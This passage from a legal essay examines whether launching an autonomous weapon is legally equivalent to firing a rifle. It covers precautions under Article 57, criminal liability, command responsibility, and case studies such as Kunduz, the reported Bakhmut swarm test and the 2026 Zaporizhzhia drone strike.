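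Jensen answers with a scenario from the researcher Merel Ekelhof. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb an enemy position but cannot see it properly in bad weather. The pilot relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer, the bomb's guidance and the staff who approved the target, including a lawyer. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or analyse the law. Such attacks are common, and few people consider them unlawful. But somebody on that staff examined that particular position. The scenario therefore shows that another person can verify a target earlier, but it does not show that verifying a description instead of a particular target is enough.

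The word "feasible" gives the person who launches some leeway. If there was no way to look at the target, looking was not feasible, and the law excuses a pilot strafing a trench on much the same grounds. But if an officer could have sent a drone with a video link and sent one without, the officer's own choice prevented looking. Whether that choice was acceptable depends on the duty to choose suitable means.

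It is also unclear how certain an attacker must be. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a single threshold of certainty because armed forces do not choose targets that way. If they are right, an army cannot show that a launch was lawful just by pointing out that its software is correct 98% of the time. The same doubt might be tolerable when tanks are about to overrun a platoon but not when the target is a parked lorry.

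### Choice of means

A rifleman has few means to choose from, though he might use the rifle instead of a grenade, or wait until the enemy soldier has walked past the house. The person who launches an autonomous system can perform the duty to choose means much better than the duty to verify targets, because people choose weapons before they use them. There may also be time to warn civilians to leave the area, although the warning would reach the enemy too.

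*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* describes a hypothetical attack on an enemy command centre next to an office building in a city. The command centre usually has five to ten civilians inside. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the command centre, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. The drone would probably kill all the soldiers, and also three to five civilians because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The article assumes that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate, but concludes that the attacker must still use the drone unless there is an overriding need to keep it for another mission.

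The article argues that the human is attacking the command centre in both cases, even though the drone shoots at the civilians it kills and the bomb only kills them along with the soldiers. The civilian deaths are then incidental harm, to be weighed under proportionality. This is persuasive only because a human has already identified the building as a military objective. When a munition searches open country, there may be no such building, and a strike on an excavator is not incidental to an attack on anything nearby.

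The example also includes only two weapons. A real commander would have to consider sending soldiers on foot, using a piloted drone and not attacking at all.

Jensen argues that the duty is the same for every technology and places no special limit on autonomous weapons. That is true when an attacker chooses among weapons. But he concedes that choosing the least dangerous of several similar targets "inherently requires judgment", so a weapon that makes this choice would have to be able to make it correctly.

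### Proportionality

A rifleman aiming at a lone enemy soldier has almost nothing to weigh, and he can see if a child steps into the line of fire. The person who launches an autonomous system has to forecast the civilian harm and the value of destroying the target when the weapon finds it, and both can change after launch.

Jensen cites two views on whether the machine could judge proportionality at the time of the strike. The legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki argues that the usual standard, what a reasonable military commander would do, need not depend on a human commander. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian doubts that a system could learn what is proportionate, because it would need precisely labeled examples, and the law's terms are deliberately vague so that people can use judgment and argue about the result later.

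Jensen replies that technical limits are not legal obstacles. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the law forbids machines from ever making such judgments, but it does not help an officer who must decide on a launch now. Until a machine can make these judgments, the officer must make them in advance or rely on cautious programmed limits.

### Cancelling or suspending an attack

A rifleman can cancel an attack until he pulls the trigger. An operator who launches an autonomous system can still cancel the attack after launch, but only while the communications link works and someone is watching.

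Jensen accepts that nobody can recall a shell, and says that for such weapons the duty lasts only until launch. He quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's point that soldiers have lacked perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult. But he also writes that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, using information from outside or from its own sensors. He therefore demands more of a loitering munition than of a shell, which makes sense because a shell is in the air for only a minute or two and much less can change in that time.

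Article 57 requires an attack to be cancelled when a problem "becomes apparent", without specifying to whom. If it must be apparent to the person who launched the system, a commander could escape the duty by not looking. The duty of constant care makes not looking harder to justify. Jensen quotes the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of the law on cyber operations, which says the duty requires awareness of the situation "at all times" and not just during preparation. He considers the duty just as constant for autonomous systems.

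### Whether Article 57 requires human judgment

Jensen argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not specify that a human must perform it. He thinks machines may one day do it as well as people or better, and that the law should demand the "best application possible" of its rules rather than the best that humans can manage. He cites Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that human control was not an end in itself. Jensen acknowledges that Germany and Greece think the law requires some human control over selecting and engaging targets, but says states have reached no consensus.

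The ICRC disagrees. In a statement Jensen quotes, it says the people who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks must make context-specific judgments, and that any AI they use must enable them to do so. The words "those who plan or decide" support the ICRC, since they refer to people. Defenders of the equivalence argument cannot easily dispute this, because their first premise is that the law places duties on people, not weapons.

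But people can use instruments to carry out their duties, and nobody objects when a pilot verifies a target by radar. Jensen is right that no clause of Article 57 specifies how much of the work an instrument may do. It is harder to decide whether a person can rely on the instrument for the entire judgment about an object that no human has considered, and the text does not settle this.

Jensen's position is also stricter than it first appears. He writes that states may neither develop nor employ an autonomous weapon that cannot apply precautions, including distinction. Taken literally, this would prohibit the Phalanx, which cannot weigh civilian harm. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* rejects the idea that the weapon itself must apply precautions. Bombs and hand grenades cannot distinguish between targets either, so the people who use them must know their limits and choose where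 to use them accordingly.

Under Jensen's defence of autonomous weapons, a capable enough machine could take over the attacker's checks, but he presents this as a future possibility. Under the other defence, an army may use quite a crude machine, but only if the person who launches it knows enough about both the machine and the area. The second defence suits today's weapons better, and it makes the lawfulness of a launch depend heavily on what that person knew.

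### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An officer launches a system over a valley containing 4 military and 36 civilian vehicles. The system carries enough munitions to strike everything it classifies as military. It recognises 90% of military vehicles and mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for military ones.

The officer can expect 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 correct strikes and 36 × 0.02 = 0.72 wrong ones. The chance that the system hits no civilian vehicle is 0.98^36, or about 48%, so the chance of at least one wrong strike is about 52%. About one strike in six hits the wrong vehicle, even with an error rate of 2%, because there are nine times as many civilian vehicles as targets.

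Changing one number at a time gives these results:

| Situation in the valley | Expected correct strikes | Expected wrong strikes | Chance of at least one wrong strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 3.6 | 0.72 | 52% |
| Civilian traffic doubles after launch | 3.6 | 1.44 | 77% |
| The military vehicles leave after launch | 0 | 0.72 | 52% |
| The system mistakes 5% of civilian vehicles, not 2% | 3.6 | 1.8 | 84% |

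To make even this simple forecast, the officer had to know how many vehicles of each kind would be in the valley during the mission, not just how many were there when a reconnaissance aircraft last flew over. The officer also had to know how often the system makes mistakes in these conditions. Sari notes that a missile that is very accurate in daylight may perform worse at night or in bad weather, and the same could be true of recognition software tested on a clear day.

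The percentages assume that errors are independent, so that mistaking one vehicle for a target does not make the system more likely to mistake another. This assumption is often unrealistic, because the software may misidentify the same model of lorry every time it appears in the same light. In the extreme case, all 36 civilian vehicles are identical and the system mistakes either all of them or none. The expected number of wrong strikes would still be 0.72, but the officer would be accepting a 2% chance of 36 wrong strikes instead of a 52% chance of at least one. An officer who knew only the average could not tell which of these risks they were accepting.

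Whether the launch is lawful also depends on the military value of the targets and the alternatives available to the officer. An expected 0.72 wrong strikes may well be excessive if the military vehicles are supply lorries, but may not be if they are tanks about to break through a defensive line. If the officer could have used a piloted drone at little extra cost or risk, the duty to choose suitable means might rule out the launch in either case.

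Suppose the traffic doubles because a market opens at noon. An officer who could have learned about the market should have planned for 72 civilian vehicles. If a landslide unexpectedly diverts traffic into the valley instead, investigators applying the law would still judge the launch on the original figure of 36. If the attack includes the whole mission and not only the launch, they would also have to ask whether anyone could have noticed the traffic and stopped the system.

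A drone can also fail for reasons other than recognition errors. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 was programmed to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. An officer who knew a drone's recognition rates perfectly could still fail to predict a crash like this.

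### The test near Bakhmut

The 2024 swarm attack near Bakhmut, if it happened as described, closely resembled the invented example, except that the drones targeted people as well as vehicles. On June 10, 2026, *New Scientist* reported that Ukrainian forces had sent ten autonomous quadcopters to the front line there in mid-2024. According to Sari's summary, the drones flew there by themselves, then onboard AI software searched a defined zone and attacked any target it identified. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut.

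The account comes from one man, the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in London. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying that there was no connection to the drones and no video, and that "everything it sees will be killed". Piloted drones later inspected the area and reportedly found that the victims included "a couple of soldiers, one truck". If each drone could strike only once, this does not explain what happened to most of the ten, unless several hit the same target.

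Nobody has independently verified the story, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Ukraine's official position is that it does not field weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. Officials at the embassy event indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. Sari finds parts of the account strange, because the drones sent back none of the performance data that testers normally want, and a harmless payload could have tested the navigation and targeting just as well.

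The published accounts do not establish what anyone had verified before the launch. Large stretches of the front are practically empty of civilians, but Sari points out that the report does not make clear whether the test area was at the time. If the operators had confirmed that it was, they had distinguished soldiers from civilians themselves, so the drones did not need to.

That would still not have protected Russian soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender. Sari argues that the drones had to be able to recognise such people, or the attack breached the duty to verify. Without that ability, the launch might also have broken the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* suggests that an army can respect that rule by using an autonomous weapon for a single strike, so that it cannot go on to kill people it has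 wounded. But with ten drones in one zone, the second could find someone the first had wounded.

Sari's remaining concern is damage to civilian property. Even a deserted village has houses, and he thinks the drones needed to be able to weigh the expected damage, or at least to hold off when they detected a risk. This may demand too much of the drones, because the operators could have decided beforehand how much damage to empty houses they would accept, as artillery commanders do. It is not known whether they did, and Small Wars Journal warns that systems working without a data link may leave no operator logs or video for investigators to check.

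## Whether the person who launches can be convicted

An officer whose launch broke the rules of attack has not necessarily committed a crime. Only serious violations of the law of armed conflict are war crimes, and a court must find that the accused had the mental element the crime requires. The same requirements apply to a rifleman or an aircraft crew.

### A breach without a crime

On October 3, 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). The attack lasted about half an hour and killed 42 people. The crew had orders to attack a different building, which the Taliban had seized. According to the investigation that US Central Command released in April 2016, the crew had taken off in a hurry without a list of protected sites. After the aircraft evaded a missile, its targeting system pointed to an empty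 field instead of the target, so the crew looked for a building that matched the description they had been given and chose the hospital.

The investigators found that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict. But General Joseph Votel, who announced the findings, said that the label "war crimes" typically applies only to intentional acts. Nobody faced criminal charges, though sixteen people, including a general, received administrative or disciplinary penalties such as removal from command, reprimands and retraining. MSF objected that an attack does not have to be intentional to be a grave breach, the treaties' term for the most serious violations.

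The Kunduz strike, in which people were in the loop throughout, is a useful baseline for judging launches. The military admitted that the attack was unlawful and disciplined the people responsible, but did not try them. An officer who received only a reprimand for a bad launch would therefore be treated no more leniently than they were, though one case cannot show how often armies prosecute honest mistakes.

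Some breaches are not crimes under the main treaties, whatever the person was thinking. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, points out that no war crimes provision covers a failure to take precautions. An officer who launches without asking which civilian vehicles use a valley may breach Article 57, but this failure can only serve as evidence of another crime, for instance by suggesting that the officer meant to hit civilians.

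The law is also unclear about people who fail to act. An operator on the loop might see a weapon heading for a school bus and not stop it. The First Additional Protocol requires states to punish grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to do so, but the states that drafted the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) could not agree on such a general rule. A rifleman who shoots at the bus has clearly acted, whereas the operator's lawyer could argue that the operator did nothing, and that a failure to act is not the crime of attacking civilians.

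### Intent and knowledge

Article 30 of the Rome Statute sets "intent and knowledge" as the default mental element. People intend their conduct if they mean to engage in it. They intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". An officer who thinks only that civilians might die, not that they will, does not fit this definition.

Two crimes in Article 8 matter most for launches. One is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. An officer who does this is guilty even if the weapon crashes in a field and hurts nobody. The Protocol's version of the crime requires death or serious injury. Bo and colleagues think that causation could be harder to prove when nobody can reconstruct how the weapon reached its decision, though in many strikes the explosion will leave little doubt about what caused the harm.

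The other crime is launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage anticipated. The words "clearly" and "overall" tend to help the accused, and neither is in the Protocol.

Neither crime fits well when an officer launches a munition to search for tanks and it hits an excavator. The officer was aiming at tanks, and the death of one driver may not be clearly excessive. A prosecutor could argue that the launch was indiscriminate, but neither treaty defines a separate war crime of failing to aim at a specific military objective. Judges have had to treat indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians and infer the intent from the circumstances.

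The best precedent for a conviction on this basis is the case of Milan Martić, who led Croatia's breakaway Serbs. In May 1995 he ordered rockets with cluster warheads fired at Zagreb, killing seven people. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that the rockets could not reliably hit a specific target at that range, that Martić knew it, and that he had therefore made civilians the object of attack. He had not chosen any of the victims. A prosecutor could make a similar argument against an officer who launches a munition into a busy city when it cannot distinguish a bus from a troop carrier.

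The tribunal's case against the Croatian general Ante Gotovina shows that this inference is harder to draw when the weapon is more accurate. The trial judges treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from any military target as evidence of an unlawful attack on the town of Knin. In 2012 the appeal judges rejected that margin because the trial judges had not justified it, and a majority acquitted him. A court trying someone for launching an autonomous weapon would also need an error rate it could justify. The army's test records might supply one, if the court could obtain them and the tests resembled battlefield conditions.

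### The dispute over recklessness

A person is reckless if they foresee that an act may cause a forbidden result and take that risk without justification. Many European legal systems use a related idea, *dolus eventualis*, for someone who foresees the result and accepts that it may happen. Negligence means failing to foresee what a careful person would have foreseen.

The Protocol's grave breaches must be "wilful". The ICRC's 1987 commentary says this covers recklessness but not ordinary negligence. The Yugoslavia tribunal took the same view of the crime of attacking civilians, including in cases about the shelling of Dubrovnik and the siege of Sarajevo. This is the best support for MSF's objection about Kunduz, although the United States has joined neither the Protocol nor the Rome Statute. Counting recklessness as wilful helps less with disproportionate attacks, because the Protocol requires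 the attacker to know that the harm will be excessive.

Many scholars conclude that Article 30 of the Rome Statute generally excludes recklessness. Recklessness might still be enough in some cases, because Article 30 applies "unless otherwise provided", and lawyers disagree about whether the word "intentionally" in Article 8 provides otherwise. ICC judges also disagreed at first about whether *dolus eventualis* was enough. A pre-trial chamber accepted it in 2007 in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, but another chamber rejected it in 2009 in the case of another Congolese defendant, Jean-Pierre Bemba, and later judgments have required virtual certainty.

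Recklessness matters more for autonomous weapons than for most others. Ohlin (2016), in *The Combatant's Stance*, expects many cases to involve commanders who recklessly deploy a system that then attacks unlawfully. He argues that international criminal law cannot deal with these cases properly because it has no equivalent of manslaughter. His concern is fair labelling, the principle that the name of an offence should match the wrong. Judges must either stretch the crime of attacking civilians to cover a reckless launch, which gives the officer the same label as someone who massacred civilians deliberately, or accept that the officer may go free.

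National law can fill some of this gap. Bo and colleagues report that some states punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, while others treat careless deployment as a disciplinary matter. American military law includes manslaughter, but a charge does not always lead to a conviction. In 2002 an American F-16 pilot bombed Canadian soldiers who were training at night near Kandahar, killing four. He had mistaken their gunfire for an attack. Prosecutors charged him with involuntary manslaughter, but the case ended two years later with a reprimand and a fine for dereliction of duty.

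### Four launchers and four riflemen

The table compares people who fire with people who launch in the same state of mind. Civilians die in every case it compares, and it leaves out national law.

| State of mind | Rifleman | Person who launches | Rome Statute | The Protocol, on the tribunal's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intends civilian deaths | Shoots a farmer, knowing he is a farmer | Sets the weapon to hunt farm vehicles with people in them | Both guilty | Both guilty |
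| Knows that deaths are nearly certain | Fires bursts into a crowd to hit one soldier | Sends a weapon after one army lorry in a traffic jam, sure that it will also hit civilian cars | Both guilty if the harm is clearly excessive | Both guilty if the harm is excessive |
| Takes a known risk | Shoots at a figure in a doorway who may be a child | Launches over a road that civilians may be using | Probably neither guilty | Both guilty if the risk was unjustified |
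| Trusts a tested system that fails | Fires at a soldier with a rifle whose tested sight has slipped | Launches within the limits in the manual, and the software fails in a way nobody foresaw | Neither guilty | Neither guilty |

The four cases support the equivalence argument in principle, because the verdict in each is the same whether the accused pulled a trigger or launched a weapon. The two acts differ in what prosecutors can prove and in how often each state of mind is likely to occur.

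Bo and colleagues warn that an autonomous weapon may let its user conceal intent or knowledge. An officer who wants to kill civilians could launch an error-prone anti-tank weapon over a village on market day and afterwards blame a fault. A rifleman who shoots a farmer at close range has fewer excuses. But the weapon's settings may also be evidence of the officer's intent, since the officer would struggle to explain a target profile for tractors.

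Near certainty depends on how much of a campaign the court considers. In the invented valley example, one mission had a 52% chance of at least one wrong strike, which is a serious risk but not a near certainty. If an army flew ten such missions and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong strike would be 1 − 0.98^360, or more than 99.9%. The headquarters that ordered all ten could be practically sure of hitting a civilian vehicle, but an officer who launched only one of them could not be.

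A court would probably not treat this as criminal knowledge. A company that builds a long tunnel may be almost sure that a worker will die, but few people would say it kills the worker intentionally. The prosecutor would also have to show that the expected harm was excessive relative to the military advantage, which might be much larger for ten missions than for one.

In practice, the two people differ most in the risk they know they are taking. A rifleman who doubts a target can often wait for a clearer view. The person who launches an autonomous system usually cannot, and if the army has tested the weapon honestly, that person has been told that it sometimes makes mistakes. Foreseeing some risk therefore cannot be enough for guilt, because every launch that went wrong would then be a crime, as would a good deal of artillery fire. The court would have to decide whether the risk was unjustified,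 given what the officer knew about the weapon, the area and the alternatives.

Lawyers disagree about how much the officer should know. According to Bo and colleagues, some argue that a user needs technical knowledge of how the weapon works, while others think understanding its likely effects in a particular attack is enough. Users can normally assume that those who designed and tested the weapon did so in good faith. A manual based on the weapon's legal review could specify where they may use it. A launch outside those limits would then be evidence of intent or knowledge, and documentary evidence this clear is rare when a soldier fires a rifle.

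The officer who trusted a tested system should usually be acquitted, and so should the rifleman with the faulty sight. Under the Rome Statute, even a careless officer could go free, because an honest mistake of fact excludes guilt if it means the officer lacked the required intent or knowledge. People also tend to trust automated systems too much, which Bo and colleagues note can keep users from noticing risks. This makes accidents more likely. It also makes recklessness harder to prove, because a person cannot recklessly take a risk they never noticed.

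Bo and colleagues want states to work out which kinds of accident users should have foreseen. They cite a theory that accidents are inevitable over time in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. If so, an army can be confident that its autonomous weapons will sometimes fail, even if no one can predict the failure that kills a particular person.

### When the subordinate is a machine

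Ohlin responds to the worry that a machine's choices might break the link between a commander and a crime. He points out that international criminal law already convicts people who commit crimes through others. He traces this idea to prosecutions after the Second World War and to the trial of Adolf Eichmann, whom an Israeli court treated as a director of the killing rather than a minor participant. Older law in some countries allowed such convictions only if the person used as an instrument was innocent. International law dropped that condition, so a commander can be guilty whether or not the instrument is also to blame.

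This undermines Sparrow's claim that nobody else is responsible for what an autonomous agent does, at least as a description of the law. But the prosecutor must still prove the commander's own mental element, so Ohlin's approach is hard to apply when the commander was reckless.

Command responsibility seems to offer a way around that problem. Article 28 of the Rome Statute limits it to forces under the commander's effective control, but its knowledge requirement is met if the commander should have known of the crimes. That standard is close to negligence and much easier to prove than intent. The Yugoslavia tribunal's statute used a somewhat different test, whether the commander "had reason to know", and the judges asked whether the commander had received information that gave notice of the crimes.

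Effective control means an actual ability to influence what subordinates do. Commanders control soldiers through orders, training and discipline, none of which works on a munition. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias tried to adapt the test in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (2020). According to Bo and colleagues, Buchan and Tsagourias hold that a commander keeps effective control by monitoring the weapon constantly in real time and being able to change its instructions, correct faults and shut it down.

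Few of the weapons that cause the most concern would meet that standard. A commander has no such control over a drone that flies without a radio link, and would therefore escape liability by using a weapon that nobody could supervise. A court could avoid this result by counting the control the commander had before launch, but it would then be judging the launch itself and would not need to treat the weapon as a subordinate.

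The duty to know is easier to adapt. Buchan and Tsagourias would expect commanders to keep up with the technology. A commander who knew about a software update that made the weapon more accurate but did not install it could be negligent, and presumably so could one who ignored reports that the same model of weapon had attacked ambulances the week before. It would be less fair to expect a commander to foresee every situation the weapon might meet and every way it might process what it sensed, and Buchan and Tsagourias question whether that is reasonable.

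Many lawyers accept all this only as an analogy. Human Rights Watch pointed out that a machine cannot commit the crime that the doctrine requires of a subordinate. Treating the weapon as a subordinate is also hard to reconcile with one of the 2019 guiding principles, which rejects anthropomorphising these weapons. Some scholars think the relationship between a commander and an autonomous weapon is similar enough to the one between a commander and a soldier. Even if they are right, Article 22 of the Rome Statute requires courts to interpret the definition of a crime strictly and forbids them to extend it by analogy. Any new offence for commanders of autonomous weapons should therefore come from legislators rather than from judges during a trial.

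Command responsibility still applies in the ordinary way when the subordinate is the person who launches. If a drone operator deliberately attacks civilians, a superior who should have known and did nothing can be convicted. But the superior's liability depends on the operator having committed a crime. If the operator was only reckless and the court does not accept recklessness as sufficient for guilt, the superior cannot be convicted under this doctrine either.

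### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

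Reports differ on whether a human or the drone chose the target. ZN.ua's *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні* attributes the decision to strike the petrol station to the onboard computer, not a human. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) reports that people programmed the drone to fly towards the area and the AI selected the object. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that operators programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station.

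All three accounts draw on the same investigation, which *The New York Times* published on August 24. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a detailed summary of the investigation, describes how Ukrainian experts think the drones work. An operator programs the drone to fly to a specific target, such as a petrol station. As it gets close, the software picks the final object, such as a propane tank, from the kinds it has learned to recognise. If they are right, a human chose the station as the target.

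The evidence for autonomy is good but comes mostly from one side of the war. The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. Ukrainian officials said the computer from the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted, so they could examine its terrain images and the code for the objects it was meant to attack. The *Times* reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians does not appear in their article. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) adds that a missing antenna would not by itself prove autonomy, because a drone can fly to programmed coordinates on an old-fashioned autopilot, but that such a drone would not need this computer.

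It is also unclear exactly where the drone exploded. On the day of the strike, Шподарева (2026) reported in *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі* that, according to the regional governor, a drone had hit the station's grounds and damaged cars there. The later accounts place the building that the drone failed to clear near the station, and DroneXL identifies it as an apartment building.

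A prosecutor might not have to answer Castellanos-Jankiewicz's question of who intended those deaths, because the Rome Statute also makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilian objects. An ordinary petrol station is a civilian object unless it makes an effective contribution to military action. If the operators knew that this station was civilian and sent the drone there, they committed that crime at launch. It would not matter that the software chose the tank, that the drone missed, or that nobody meant to kill these three people.

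Even if ZN.ua is right that the computer chose the station, the operators might still be convicted. Someone loaded a target profile for propane tanks and sent the drone over a city, where most such tanks are civilian. The case would be harder because the prosecutor could not show that a human had selected a particular station, but the operators would still have chosen what kind of object to attack.

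The operators' best defence is probably that they believed the station supplied the Ukrainian army. If a court accepted this, the prosecutor would have to prove that they knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. The pattern of attacks weakens the defence but does not rule it out. DroneXL reports that the city's acting mayor told CNN that Russian drones had hit its petrol stations 54 times in the 24 days to July 27. Local air defence officials said they did not know why Russia had chosen such targets for its autonomous tests. *Russia's new target* (Paton Walsh, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a policeman who ran to help at a burning station and heard a second drone coming down. That suggests a willingness to hit rescuers, but it is not evidence about the people who launched the drone on July 6.

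A charge of attacking civilians would be harder to prove than one of attacking a civilian object. Under the Rome Statute, the prosecutor might argue that the operators were aiming at the people who use the station. Under the Protocol's wider standard, recklessness could be enough, and the experimental nature of the weapon would help the prosecution, because anyone who tests a weapon over an inhabited city to find its mistakes can hardly claim not to have foreseen any. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told the *Times* that the Russians were looking for the system's mistakes so that they could fix them.

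The ICC could try the case even though Russia has not joined the court, because the strike took place in Ukraine. In 2024 it issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian figures over missile attacks on Ukraine's power grid, accusing them of directing attacks at civilian objects and causing excessive civilian harm. Those cases concern people who allegedly directed a campaign, not the crews who fired the missiles. Prosecutors could treat the attacks on petrol stations in the same way, and might find it easier to identify the headquarters that ordered them than the person who launched one drone.

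Much of this would change if the same drone had been sent to a military recruitment office, another kind of target that Russia has reportedly focused its tests on. If a court accepted that the office was a military objective and the drone hit an apartment building on the way, the operators would not have directed an attack at anything civilian. The prosecutor would then have to prove that they knew the harm would be clearly excessive, or persuade the court that recklessness is enough.

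## Whether a human at the trigger does better

Anyone who compares launching with firing needs some idea of how well people decide whether to fire. Critics of autonomous weapons tend to picture a soldier who looks at the target, recognises it and holds back when in doubt, while defenders of the equivalence argument tend to picture one who is often wrong and rarely punished. Experiments on how people make decisions and records of real strikes can test both pictures.

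### Mistakes by people who fired

Some of the best evidence from real operations comes from CNA (2018), a non-profit American research organisation that analyses military operations. Its report, *Redefining Human Control*, which draws on some 16 years of US operations, found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces in Afghanistan. In those cases, soldiers aimed at civilians they believed to be fighters.

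In May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw four people on a nearby ridge who seemed to be digging a fighting position. The enemy had attacked the soldiers every day for a week. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. They were girls cutting grass with sickles, and they had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass. The attack on them killed one girl and wounded four.

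Soldiers also mistake their own side for the enemy. In the major combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 US casualties, or 17%.

More time to look does not always help. In February 2010 a Predator drone crew watched a group of vehicles in Uruzgan province for about three and a half hours. Analysts studying the same video from another location reported that children were present. They could contact the troops on the ground only through the drone crew, and the troops never received the warning. Helicopters attacked the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties. The pilots stopped when they saw people running away in brightly coloured clothes, which suggested that they were women.

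The strongest argument in CNA's cases for a human at the trigger is that the pilots stopped when they saw coloured clothing. Nobody had told them to look out for it, but they understood what it meant. An autonomous munition would have stopped only if its designers had anticipated something similar. But the drone crew had watched the same vehicles for hours, and its descriptions led the troops on the ground to mistake the vehicles for a threat.

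CNA concluded that human control of the trigger is too narrow a safeguard on its own, mainly because better planning seemed to protect civilians in Afghanistan. From 2009, the international force's planners began studying normal civilian life in an area and placing snipers in advance so that troops would be less likely to need artillery or bombs. Mistakes such as those in Uruzgan and Kunar still happened, but the force caused fewer civilian casualties over time, with no apparent harm to its missions or its own troops. CNA attributes much of this to soldiers having fewer decisions to make under pressure. Other aspects of the war also changed in those years, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of better planning.

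CNA also cites a study which found that drone strikes in Afghanistan caused civilian casualties at ten times the rate of strikes by manned aircraft, even though the drones had sharp cameras, precise weapons and a human in the loop. The study attributed this to a complicated chain of command and poor information sharing. CNA cautions that the result applies only to that time and place.

In a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) recommends an approach similar to CNA's. He wants the Pentagon to stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon, and to define appropriate human judgment for the whole engagement process.

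This evidence does not show that the human at the trigger is useless. CNA's cases are failures, and a soldier who looks again and holds fire leaves no casualties to investigate. We therefore cannot infer how often soldiers misidentify people from the fact that misidentification caused half of the casualties. CNA asked states to compare how often autonomous and other weapons attack the wrong target, and that comparison would settle most of the argument.

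### Heller's case against the idealised soldier

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Heller, a law professor at the University of Copenhagen, argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger. Heller draws on decades of psychological research to show that real soldiers do none of this reliably.

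In one experiment, American military cadets saw a face and then briefly saw a man holding a gun or a tool. They mistook tools for guns more often after seeing Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. In another, students holding a gun were more likely than students holding a ball to see a gun in someone else's hand. When researchers made police officers anxious, the officers chose wrongly in nearly 20% of cases, almost twice as often as calm officers. Experience did not reliably help. When naval air-defence officers judged the threat from simulated aircraft, the experienced ones showed the same biases as trainees.

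All of these were simulations with no lives at risk. People would probably perform worse in real combat, as Heller argues, but the percentages do not necessarily apply there.

One of his real cases is the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on July 3, 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system correctly tracked the airliner as climbing, but crew members misread the data and reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. The captain, who already suspected it was hostile, ordered his crew to fire.

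Heller cites two explanations for this. One writer blames confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, and others blame "undertrust", an unreasonable reluctance to rely on a machine. Both plausibly explain the same disaster, which is a reason for caution about drawing psychological lessons from single cases.

Heller's most important claim for comparing a launch with a shot is that people have more time to decide before a launch. A soldier who fires, or who supervises a weapon in battle, has to act fast and on instinct. The people who program and activate an autonomous weapon decide in what he calls "the cooler moments before combat begins", when they can consult others, consider alternatives and sleep before deciding. He therefore prefers what the engineer M.L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification" to meaningful human control. Under certification,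 people would choose a lawful target or type of target in advance and certify that the weapon can carry out the attack at least as well as soldiers could.

If he is right, the person who launches an autonomous system has an advantage over the rifleman. But a calm person can still lack facts, such as whether an excavator will drive into the area an hour later.

People with time to think make the same mistakes. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military expected a suicide attack from a car of the same make and model as the one it hit, and the operators ignored signs that this was a different car. The general who investigated blamed confirmation bias. Heller uses the case as evidence against human soldiers' judgment, but it is also evidence against relying too much on distance from the fighting to prevent such mistakes.

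### The school in Minab

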